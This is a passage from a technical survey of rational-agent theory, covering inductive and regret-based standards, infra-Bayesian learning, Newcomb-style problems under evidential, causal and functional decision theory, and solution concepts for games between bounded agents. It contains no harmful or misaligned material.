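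The auction needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses do. If every hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent takes g(t) times a factor that must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes. Only a finite number of hypotheses take part at a time.

Except in trivial cases, every agent needs that extra factor. Without it, some hypothesis in the class could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would always reject this hypothesis and could never test it, because testing it means taking the recommended option.

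### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

The same kind of self-reference occurs in the offer described earlier, which Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 1/2, and a risky option pays 1 only if the agent's program takes the safe one. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was going to take, and the other option would always be worth more. So no deterministic agent can both be logically omniscient and follow expected utility theory.

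Vanishing regret is also impossible. Suppose a deterministic agent faces the offer many times and takes the safe option in a share s of the rounds. It earns s/2 per round on average. Given the payoffs set in those rounds, it would have earned 1/2 per round by always taking the safe option and s by always taking the risky one.

| Share of safe choices | Agent earns | Always safe | Always risky | Regret per round |
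|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Regret per round is at least 0.25, and the agent with the least regret earns only half as much as one that always plays safe.

The agent can avoid regret here by tossing a coin to choose, if whoever sets the payoff can only run the agent's program with a separate coin. Each option is then worth 0.5 on average, and so is the agent's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in this way, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

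They also show that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their example, option A pays 0.25 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes A, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B earns 0.25 and has no regret. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and decision theorists disagree about what a rational agent should do in it, so adopting regret as a standard means taking a side in that disagreement.

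The inductive standard requires the agent to learn to take the safe option. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent must eventually average at least 0.5 per round, which it can do only by taking the safe option in nearly every round. A hypothesis that recommends the risky option and predicts a reward of 1 earns 0 whenever the agent tests it, so its record falls by 1 each time.

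### Measuring losses against the true optimum

In a simulation, researchers can often compute the best possible action and don't need rival hypotheses. Qian and colleagues use this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The "rational value loss" of an action is

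Q*(s, a°) − Q*(s, a),

where a° is the best action. If the best action is worth 8 and the agent takes one worth 6, the loss is 2.

The "expected rational value risk" is the sum of the expected losses over a run in deployment. It equals the reward the agent misses on average compared with an optimal agent, so it is a form of regret. The "empirical" version averages the losses over the states visited in training. Qian and colleagues call the absolute difference between the two the "rational risk gap". A small gap means the training figure is a good guide to deployment, not that the agent is rational. An agent that loses 50 in both settings has a gap of 0, while one that loses 1 in training and 3 in deployment has a gap of 2.

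They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

β₁W(starting states) + β₂W(transitions) + 2LH√(2 log|A|) + 4ΣR_h + 6H²√(log(4H/δ)/(2T)).

The first two terms are "extrinsic". W measures how far the deployment environment differs from the training environment in its starting states and in how actions change the state. The other terms are "intrinsic". H is the number of steps in a run, |A| is the number of actions, and L describes how strongly changing the policy affects which states the agent visits. R_h measures the flexibility of the agent's value functions by how well they can fit random noise. T is the number of training runs.

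The bound can be very loose. With 100 steps, 10,000 training runs and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 1,270. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no agent can miss out on more than 100 in total reward per run. More training shrinks the last term but not the one that contains L, so the bound doesn't show that the gap vanishes even when the environments are identical.

Qian and colleagues tested the bound's predictions about what should make the gap larger or smaller, using a standard algorithm, Deep Q-Network, on two small grid tasks, Taxi and Cliff Walking. The environment replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones during training but not in deployment. The gap grew as the share of random actions rose from 0 to 70%, which is what the extrinsic terms predict. Varying the training environment, a technique called domain randomisation, reduced the gap.

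The evidence on flexibility is weaker. The theory suggests that penalising large network weights should help, because it makes the value functions less flexible. With a penalty strength of 10^-3, the average gap fell from 35 to 15 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. But in Cliff Walking, a strength of 10^-4 reduced the gap only to 204, while the weakest penalty, 10^-7, reduced it to 163. If lower flexibility fully explained the improvement, the weakest penalty should have helped least. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the unpenalised runs in Taxi varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.

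### What the inductive standard permits

Unlike Qian and colleagues' measures, the inductive standard can't be used to judge a finite stretch of decisions. An agent could take the digit over the 0.6 for its first trillion rounds and still comply, so an evaluator who observes an agent for a week can't show that it violates the standard. A regret bound with stated constants is more useful because it limits the losses at every T.

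The standard's requirements also depend on the class of hypotheses. Suppose one option pays 1 in even rounds and 0 in odd rounds, and the alternative always pays 0.6. If every hypothesis in the class recommends the same option with the same promise in every round, an agent can meet the standard by taking the 0.6 in nearly every round. It only has to test the other option in occasional, increasingly rare odd rounds, to justify rejecting hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 from that option. Adding a hypothesis that can tell even rounds from odd ones raises the requirement to an average of 0.8 per round. A larger class makes the standard more demanding, but it also gives the auction more hypotheses to run and test. The order of the hypotheses on the list matters too, much as a prior does for a Bayesian agent.

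Oesterheld and colleagues also restrict the standard to the reward in the current round. Suppose "spend" gives a reward of 0.6 but makes every option in the next round worthless, while "save" gives 0.5 and doesn't affect later rounds. If a hypothesis recommends spending and promises 0.6, or 0 in a worthless round, an agent that follows it always receives the promised reward. The agent must therefore learn to spend, which earns 0.3 per round on average, although saving would earn 0.5. A designer can avoid this by treating a whole plan as one option and the plan's total reward as the reward for that option, but the agent then has fewer rounds to learn from.

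### Learning when no hypothesis is fully true

Many guarantees for learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this assumption fails when learners meet each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H. If Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a natural, general class that contains the strategies of its own learners is the "grain of truth" problem, which remains open. The inductive agent has a similar limitation, since it needs more computing power than any hypothesis it covers.

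Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let hypotheses describe the environment only in part. A robot might have a precise model of how objects move but only loose limits on what people will do. Formally, a model M gives each action a set of probability distributions, and the environment can pick any of them in each round, even with hostile intent. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Regret is then

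T × (the best action's worst-case value) − (the agent's expected total reward).

Suppose the agent knows only that one lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 in each round, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second lever guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round, so the benchmark over 1,000 rounds is 400. If the first lever's probability is in fact 0.7 throughout and the second's is 0.4, an agent that always pulls the second lever has an ordinary regret of 300 but no regret by this standard. The standard becomes more demanding if the class also contains more precise models. If the first lever pays with a probability of at least 0.6 in one of these models, and that model is correct, the agent has to discover this and earn close to 0.6 per round.

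Appel and Kosoy proved that this kind of regret can be limited to about √T growth in two settings, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for the case where rewards and constraints are linear and the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. The algorithm maintains a region of possible average outcomes and picks the action with the best worst case in that region. If the observed averages stray too far from the region, the algorithm enlarges it and chooses again, which happens only about log T times. Their first version had a regret of about T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Ignoring constants, this reduces the regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

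Small changes make the problem intractable. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, even finding the best action for a known model is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

Infra-Bayesianism, the wider theory behind this work, also judges each policy by its worst case over a set of possibilities. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and compared it with Bayesian agents on a choice between two levers, one giving a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the 70% lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian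 agent prepares for the worse case.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over a Bayesian agent whose starting probability is badly wrong. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the dangerous lever adds 9.6 to regret on average in a risky world, while each pull of the other lever adds 0.4 in a safe one. Once a Bayesian agent knew which lever paid more often, it would avoid the dangerous lever if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the poorer lever 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this loss from caution. They also acknowledge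 that their regret bounds grow in proportion to T, so the bounds don't guarantee that average regret vanishes.

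## Deciding how an agent's choice bears on what it expects

An evaluator assesses a choice by comparing its outcome with what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. When the environment contains someone who predicts the agent's choices, "what would have happened" has more than one meaning, and the verdict can depend on which meaning the evaluator uses. Decision theorists have argued about this for more than fifty years, mostly using a few short problems.

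### Three problems

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the opaque one ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise.

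In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor put the million in a box if she predicted that the agent would one-box on seeing it.

In the third problem, an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, with the same payoffs as before. The two run the same code on the same inputs but can't communicate.

Telling an agent to maximise expected utility doesn't settle these problems. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem cares only about money. If it lets the probability of a full box vary with its choice, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the agent might instead use the same probability p of a full box for both choices. Then one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing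 is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

Both calculations multiply the same utilities by probabilities. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) concludes that expected utility identifies a best action only when combined with a method for working out what would happen under each action.

With these sums, the two calculations disagree whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that someone could build such a predictor today by using statistical patterns in how people choose.

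### Conditioning and intervening

Causal graphs make the difference between the two calculations precise. Each node is a variable, and each arrow is a direct causal influence. Conditioning on a variable means learning its value and revising the probabilities of everything correlated with it. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside. We represent this by deleting the arrows into the variable, fixing its value and recomputing the probabilities of only the variables downstream.

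The smoking lesion problem shows how much the results can differ. In this hypothetical, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Then 89.2% of smokers get cancer (P(cancer | smoke) = 0.892), compared with 10.8% of non-smokers. If a researcher instead made randomly chosen people smoke, only 50% of them would get cancer (P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.5), the same percentage as if the researcher had stopped them from smoking.

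An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem needs a common cause of the choice and the prediction, such as a predisposition to one-box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent this more systematically. They give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its policy. The mechanism of the prediction is the predictor's method, which depends on that policy. Two routes therefore lead from the policy to the payoff:

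policy → decision → payoff

policy → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

In the transparent version, the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing, so another arrow runs from the prediction to the decision.

### Three formulas

Let U be the utility, D the decision, O what the agent has observed and Π its policy. Each theory tells the agent to maximise a different quantity:

- evidential decision theory (EDT): E[U | D = d, O = o];
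- causal decision theory (CDT): E[U | do(D = d), O = o];
- functional decision theory (FDT): E[U | do(Π = π)], in a graph that includes logical as well as physical dependence.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. An EDT agent conditions on its decision, and learning that it one-boxes would be evidence about its policy, and so about the prediction. The agent one-boxes because that has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

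A CDT agent intervenes on its decision, which deletes the arrow from policy to decision. The decision then carries no information about the prediction. It affects the payoff only directly, and two-boxing adds $1,000, so the agent two-boxes.

An FDT agent intervenes on its policy, which affects both its action and the prediction. Like an EDT agent, it therefore compares an expected $990,000 from one-boxing with $11,000 from two-boxing, and one-boxes. But it does so because it treats the prediction as depending on its policy, whereas the EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction.

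The logical graph matters when the agent faces its copy. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two ways of intervening on a policy. A physical intervention changes the compiled program on the agent's own machine and does not affect the copy. A logical intervention changes how the source code compiles wherever it runs, so the copy changes too. With logical interventions, the agent compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, so it cooperates.

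In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares call this kind of connection "subjunctive dependence". In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other.

### Six theories

The formulas differ in whether the agent conditions, intervenes physically or intervenes logically. They also differ in whether it chooses a decision given what it has observed ("updateful") or a whole policy without conditioning on its observations ("updateless"). MacDermott and colleagues combine these options to get six theories.

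| Theory | How the agent evaluates an option | Newcomb | Transparent version | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the decision | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the decision | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes logically on the decision | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the policy | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
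| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the policy | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes logically on the policy | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

Scott Garrabrant's earlier scheme had eight positions because it treated the choice between physical and logical control as a separate question. MacDermott and colleagues merged two pairs of these positions because, for an evidential agent, evidence about what it does here is also evidence about what similar agents do elsewhere.

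The three problems can't tell all six theories apart. EDT and updateful FDT give the same answers throughout, as do updateless EDT and FDT.

A problem called XOR blackmail separates EDT from updateful FDT. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or there are termites and the homeowner won't pay. For an EDT agent holding the letter, paying is a sign that there are no termites and refusing is a sign that there are, so it pays, even though paying doesn't get rid of termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, homeowners who pay receive the letter 90% of the time and lose an extra $900 on average. CDT and FDT agents refuse, and MacDermott and colleagues expect updateful FDT agents to refuse too.

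Updateless EDT and FDT are harder to separate. MacDermott and colleagues say the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning that problem. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to mislead them wouldn't exist.

### Choosing without updating

An agent in the transparent version needs a response to a full box and a response to an empty one, which gives four policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, the policies' average winnings are as follows.

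| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

An updateless agent picks the policy worth $990,010, so it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees a full box. A CDT or EDT agent that sees a full box compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes the $1,000 as well. Because the predictor expects this, such agents average only $11,000.

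To one-box here, an agent has to compare policies instead of single decisions, and it also has to leave its observation out of the calculation. If it conditions on seeing the full box first, it assumes the million is there whichever policy it picks, so taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better. This is why MacDermott and colleagues prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection". The agent still uses its observations, but only to look up which part of its policy applies.

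CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to one-boxing if they could do so before the prediction. The dispute is about an agent that hasn't bound itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if committing to an action is rational, so is predictably acting as if one had committed. Schwarz rejects this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He accepts that one would benefit from turning one's future self into an automaton that one-boxes. But the automaton wouldn't be making a decision when the boxes appeared, so its success wouldn't show that anyone can rationally decide to one-box.

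*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that is certain to kill the agent painfully, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she errs only once in 10^24 cases. An FDT agent takes the left box. As a policy, taking the left box carries a 1 in 10^24 chance of death, while taking the right box always costs $100, so going left is better in expectation unless the agent values avoiding this death at more than $10^26. The *Critique* counters that an agent who is certain of the outcome of each option should take the better one. FDT violates this principle by design, because it evaluates the policy as if the agent had not yet seen the bomb.

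### What each agent has to know

An agent would also need different evidence to apply each formula. Suppose 1,000 people face Newcomb's problem, and half would one-box if left alone. A researcher could run three studies.

- The researcher only watches. One-boxers average about $990,000 and two-boxers about $11,000. These are the figures that an EDT agent needs.
- After the predictor has filled the boxes, the researcher tosses a coin to decide what each person must take. About half the boxes in each group are full, so the averages are about $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. These are the figures for CDT, provided that the predictor couldn't foresee the toss.
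- Before the predictor examines anyone, the researcher randomly assigns each person a policy to follow. If the predictor remains 99% accurate, the averages are $990,000 and $11,000 again. These are the figures for updateless CDT.

No corresponding study exists for FDT, because nobody can change a function's output in every program that computes it. A researcher could edit an agent's source code before making copies, but this wouldn't affect an independently written program that computes the same function. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", since nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know, even in principle. They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, because it requires only observations of agents' policies and results.

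In a simulation, the designer can directly specify how the environment depends on the agent's choice. For instance, the infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built passes its policy to the environment along with its action, so the environment can respond to both.

### Supposing the impossible

Logical interventions are difficult because a deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact. If the program one-boxes on a given input, "this program two-boxes on this input" is as false as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". An FDT agent still has to work out what would follow if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of the relevant dependencies, and they call learning such a graph perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

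Soares and Fallenstein tried replacing the graph with a search for proofs. Starting with the best payoff, their method looks for an option X such that "if the program outputs X, it gets this payoff" is provable. Suppose the options High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. Then it is provable that the program doesn't output Medium. In standard logic, any "if" statement with a false condition is true, so "if the program outputs Medium, it gets 3" is also provable. If the search tries Medium first, it selects Medium as the best option, although High has a higher payoff. The method avoids this error when evaluating its own choices, but it still needs a provable outcome for each good option, which is a problem in environments that involve chance.

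Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, sees no need for impossible suppositions. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here", which might be true or false. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea. Most people don't know which procedure produces their decisions, so they can suppose that it outputs one-boxing. The impossibility arises only for agents who are certain which function they compute. An AI system that can read its own source code may be such an agent, and FDT's developers had such systems in mind. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even then, because philosophers have several accounts of reasoning from impossible assumptions. He considers the choice among them still open. One of his suggestions is to let artificial agents learn which graphs work best across a range of typical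 situations.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a more general doubt. A written decision problem already separates the agent from its environment, so someone outside can easily substitute different agents and see what each would get. An agent inside the world can't observe how the environment would respond to outputs it never produces, and the question of how it would respond may have no uniquely correct answer.

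### When the agent can see the prediction

Some versions of the transparent problem are inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills the box if she predicts that the agent will one-box, and the problem doesn't specify what the agent sees in that prediction. An agent could adopt the policy of one-boxing only if the million is absent. If she predicts one-boxing, she fills the box and the agent two-boxes. If she predicts two-boxing, she leaves it empty and the agent one-boxes. She is wrong every time, which contradicts the assumption that she is 99% accurate. In the graph, the decision and the prediction influence each other, forming a loop that causal graphs of this kind don't allow.

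One solution is to ban such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on the policy. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and fills the box if the forecast is one-boxing. The contrary agent would two-box on seeing the million, so the predictor correctly forecasts this and leaves the box empty. The agent then one-boxes, which doesn't falsify the forecast because the forecast was about a full box.

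A drawback of this solution is that a record of boxes and choices can't establish that the predictor is 99% accurate, because when the box is empty, nobody sees what the agent would have done with a full one. The evaluator also needs evidence about the agents' policies, for example from reading their code.

### Disputes about the graph

In the common notation, EDT and CDT can use the same graph for Newcomb's problem and differ only in the operation they perform on it, so their disagreement isn't about money, physics or the predictor's record. CDT and updateless CDT use the same operation, but on different nodes. Several other disputes concern which graph is correct, and the notation can't settle those.

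FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem depends partly on whether the model has an arrow from the agent's policy to the prediction. The *Critique* imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Changing an English agent's policy wouldn't change her forecast, so there is no arrow and an FDT agent would two-box. An EDT agent who took the correlation at face value would still one-box. The *Critique* argues that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing, the answer that motivated it, in most versions of the problem.

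Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, measures the strength of a similar arrow, from the decision theory a person follows to the prediction. With the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, making everyone follow CDT instead of EDT increases average winnings only if it raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points. A predictor who uses age and education might meet this condition, but one who reads brain activity probably wouldn't.

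An updateless CDT agent's decision also depends on when it chooses its policy. In MacDermott and colleagues' graph, the policy physically affects the prediction, so updateless CDT agents one-box. Soares and Fallenstein consider a blackmailer who predicts an agent from a stolen copy of its original code. Nothing the agent does afterwards can physically affect that copy, so an updateless CDT agent pays the blackmailer. If Newcomb's predictor also worked from an old copy, the same reasoning would lead the agent to two-box.

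Another dispute is about what the agent observes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge will usually not mistake a correlation for a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem, if an EDT agent can already feel the inclination that the predictor detected, its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction, and it takes both boxes. To preserve the conflict between EDT and CDT, Neal stipulates that nothing the agent knows, including how its deliberation is going, should change the estimated accuracy of the prediction for either choice.

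Neal also questions whether the agent knows which node it occupies. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell it was a simulation. Suppose the agent gives even odds to being the simulation and cares only about what the real participant receives. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If it is the real participant, one-boxing gives up $1,000. One-boxing is better by $499,500 on average, so even CDT recommends it. Neal defends two-boxing when the predictor is less accurate and doesn't simulate anyone.

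Sjölander objects that the notation of MacDermott and colleagues doesn't formally separate an agent's beliefs about expected utility from the true values. An agent with a mistaken graph can apply its theory perfectly and still choose badly, so an evaluator needs one graph for the world and another for the agent's model of it. Sjölander's framework includes a variable for that model.

Another problem for FDT is that its graph depends on which physical processes run the same algorithm. The *Critique* describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" in that country, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. Whether an arrow connects them therefore depends on how we interpret the display, and the *Critique* argues that no further physical fact determines which interpretation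 is correct.

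## Deciding what is assumed about other agents

Newcomb's problem includes the predictor's accuracy, but in a game the other player is also choosing, and an evaluator has to assume something about how that player chooses. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. An agent that always defects scores 100 against another constant defector, and no other strategy would score more. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection scores 5 + 99 = 104, while cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting scores 297 + 5 = 302. So constant defection is the best strategy against a constant defector but a very poor one against tit-for-tat, and a solution concept has to specify which opponent a rational agent should expect.

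### Rationality relations

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, made this assumption an explicit part of the model. They draw a causal graph of the game with a mechanism node for each variable, like the graphs of Newcomb's problem. A rationality relation r lists the policies that count as rational for an agent, given the setting m of all the other mechanisms, including the other players' policies. For best response, the relation is

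π ∈ r(m) exactly when π maximises E[U | π, m].

The relation gives a list because several policies may tie. A combination of policies is a rational outcome if every agent's policy is on that agent's list, given the other agents' policies. If each agent makes only one decision, the rational outcomes under best response are the Nash equilibria.

An analyst can replace the relation without changing the rest of the model. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two warehouse robots. Robot One fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly, but sometimes breaks things when moving quickly. Robot Two sees how Robot One moves and then decides whether to patrol. Patrolling lets it repair breakages, but uses energy and may block Robot One. The expected payoffs are as follows, with Robot One's first.

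| | Robot Two patrols | Robot Two stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Robot One moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot One moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Three solution concepts give different verdicts on the robots' strategies.

| Robot One | Robot Two | Nash | Subgame perfect | Trembling hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Always patrols | Yes | No | No |
| Slow | Patrols only after a quick move | Yes | Yes | No |
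| Quick | Patrols only after a quick move | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Subgame perfection requires a best response in every part of the game that an analyst can solve separately, even parts that the players never reach. It rules out patrolling after a slow move, which would earn Robot Two 5 instead of 6. Trembling-hand perfection also allows for small mistakes. Suppose Robot Two intends to patrol only after a quick move, but errs with probability ε after a quick move and ε′ after a slow one. Robot One then earns 2 + 2ε by moving quickly and 2 − ε′ by moving slowly, so it should move quickly.

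A relation can also accept any policy that comes within some margin of the best one, which is one way to model agents that satisfice. The margin can greatly change which policies count as rational. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent earns that lower level, plus 4 if its own level was the lower one, or plus 2 if the levels were equal. If both choose 7, each earns 9, but an agent that drops to 6 earns 10. At every matching level above 0, an agent can likewise gain 1 by undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and earn 2. If the agents ignore gains of 1 or less, both choosing 7 counts as rational, and so does matching at any other level.

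### Whether two agents count as one

The choice of relation can affect how many agents there are. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when a group can be modelled as a single agent. They are concerned about safety, because several simple AI systems might together pursue a goal that none of them has individually. They count a group as a collective agent if a model with one agent in place of the group predicts the same behaviour, including after someone changes the payoffs.

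In their example, two agents always receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and 0 if they differ. A single agent choosing for both would pick option 1 twice. Under best response, both choosing option 0 is also a rational outcome, because an agent that switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. The single-agent model excludes this outcome, so the pair is not a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues then replace best response with "first-mover rationality", in which each agent assumes that the other will respond to its choice as well as possible. Both agents then choose option 1, as the single-agent model predicts.

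First-mover rationality works here because the two agents want the same thing. In Battle of the Sexes, one player gets 2 and the other 1 if both go to the opera, the payoffs are reversed if both go to the football, and both get nothing if they go to different events. If both reason as first movers, each assumes the other will follow, so each goes to their own favourite and gets nothing. First-mover rationality doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma either, because the other player's best response is to defect whatever the first mover does.

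Even when every agent best-responds, how well a group can be modelled as a single agent can depend on how the group makes decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They compared a model that treats each country as one agent with a baseline that always predicts the same levels. The model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's when the median vote decided, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen did.

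### Players that can't count the rounds

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a good common test because most of the concepts in use have been worked out for it. Players with unlimited computing power defect in every round if they know how many rounds there are. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player might cooperate. A player who might cooperate in that round could gain by defecting instead, and the other player couldn't punish this because it already defects in every later round.

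The argument requires a player to recognise the last round, and a small enough machine can't do that. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, needs only two states. Against it, the only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the 100th, which gains 2. An automaton needs 100 states to do this. With fewer, it would return to an earlier cooperative state before the last round and keep cooperating in a loop. Defecting in round 99 instead earns 5 + 1 = 6 over the last two rounds, the same as cooperating in both, and defecting any earlier is worse. So if both players have at most 99 states, both playing grim trigger and cooperating throughout is an equilibrium.

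Whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium depends on the payoffs. *Bounded Rationality* (Smith, 2004), a review of such models, gives it as the equilibrium strategy in a game where the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 4. If that payoff is 5, an opponent of tit-for-tat can play defect, cooperate, defect over the last three rounds and earn 10 instead of 9. An automaton with 98 states can do this, so tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium.

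Cooperation is also possible between automata that have more states than there are rounds. Neyman restates his 1985 result on this in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives an average payoff within 1/k of full cooperation. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later showed that only one player's automaton needs to be limited in size, and that the limit can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. In Smith's account of their theorem, an average payoff of at least 3 − ε is possible over n rounds if one automaton has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c = ε/(6(1 + ε)). For ε = 0.1 and 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 36,000 states.

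These automata have enough states to count the rounds, so the equilibrium strategy makes them use those states for something else. In the opening rounds, each player makes a random series of moves, which Smith calls a business card. The players then alternate between long stretches of cooperation and short sequences of moves that depend on both cards. To follow these sequences, an automaton has to store a response to every possible card, which leaves too few states for counting. If a player makes a wrong move, the other defects for the rest of the game.

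If the automata are large enough to do both, cooperation disappears. Neyman notes that once every player's automaton has more states than some exponential function of the number of rounds, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for unlimited players.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises obtaining cooperation by "exhausting" the machine in this way, because the pattern collapses under any noise. One misread move would be enough to set off permanent defection. Limits on memory also make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, in long games between suitably limited automata, the equilibrium payoffs come to include every feasible combination that gives each player at least what it can secure alone, and the payoffs from mutual defection are still among them.

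### Programs that read each other's code

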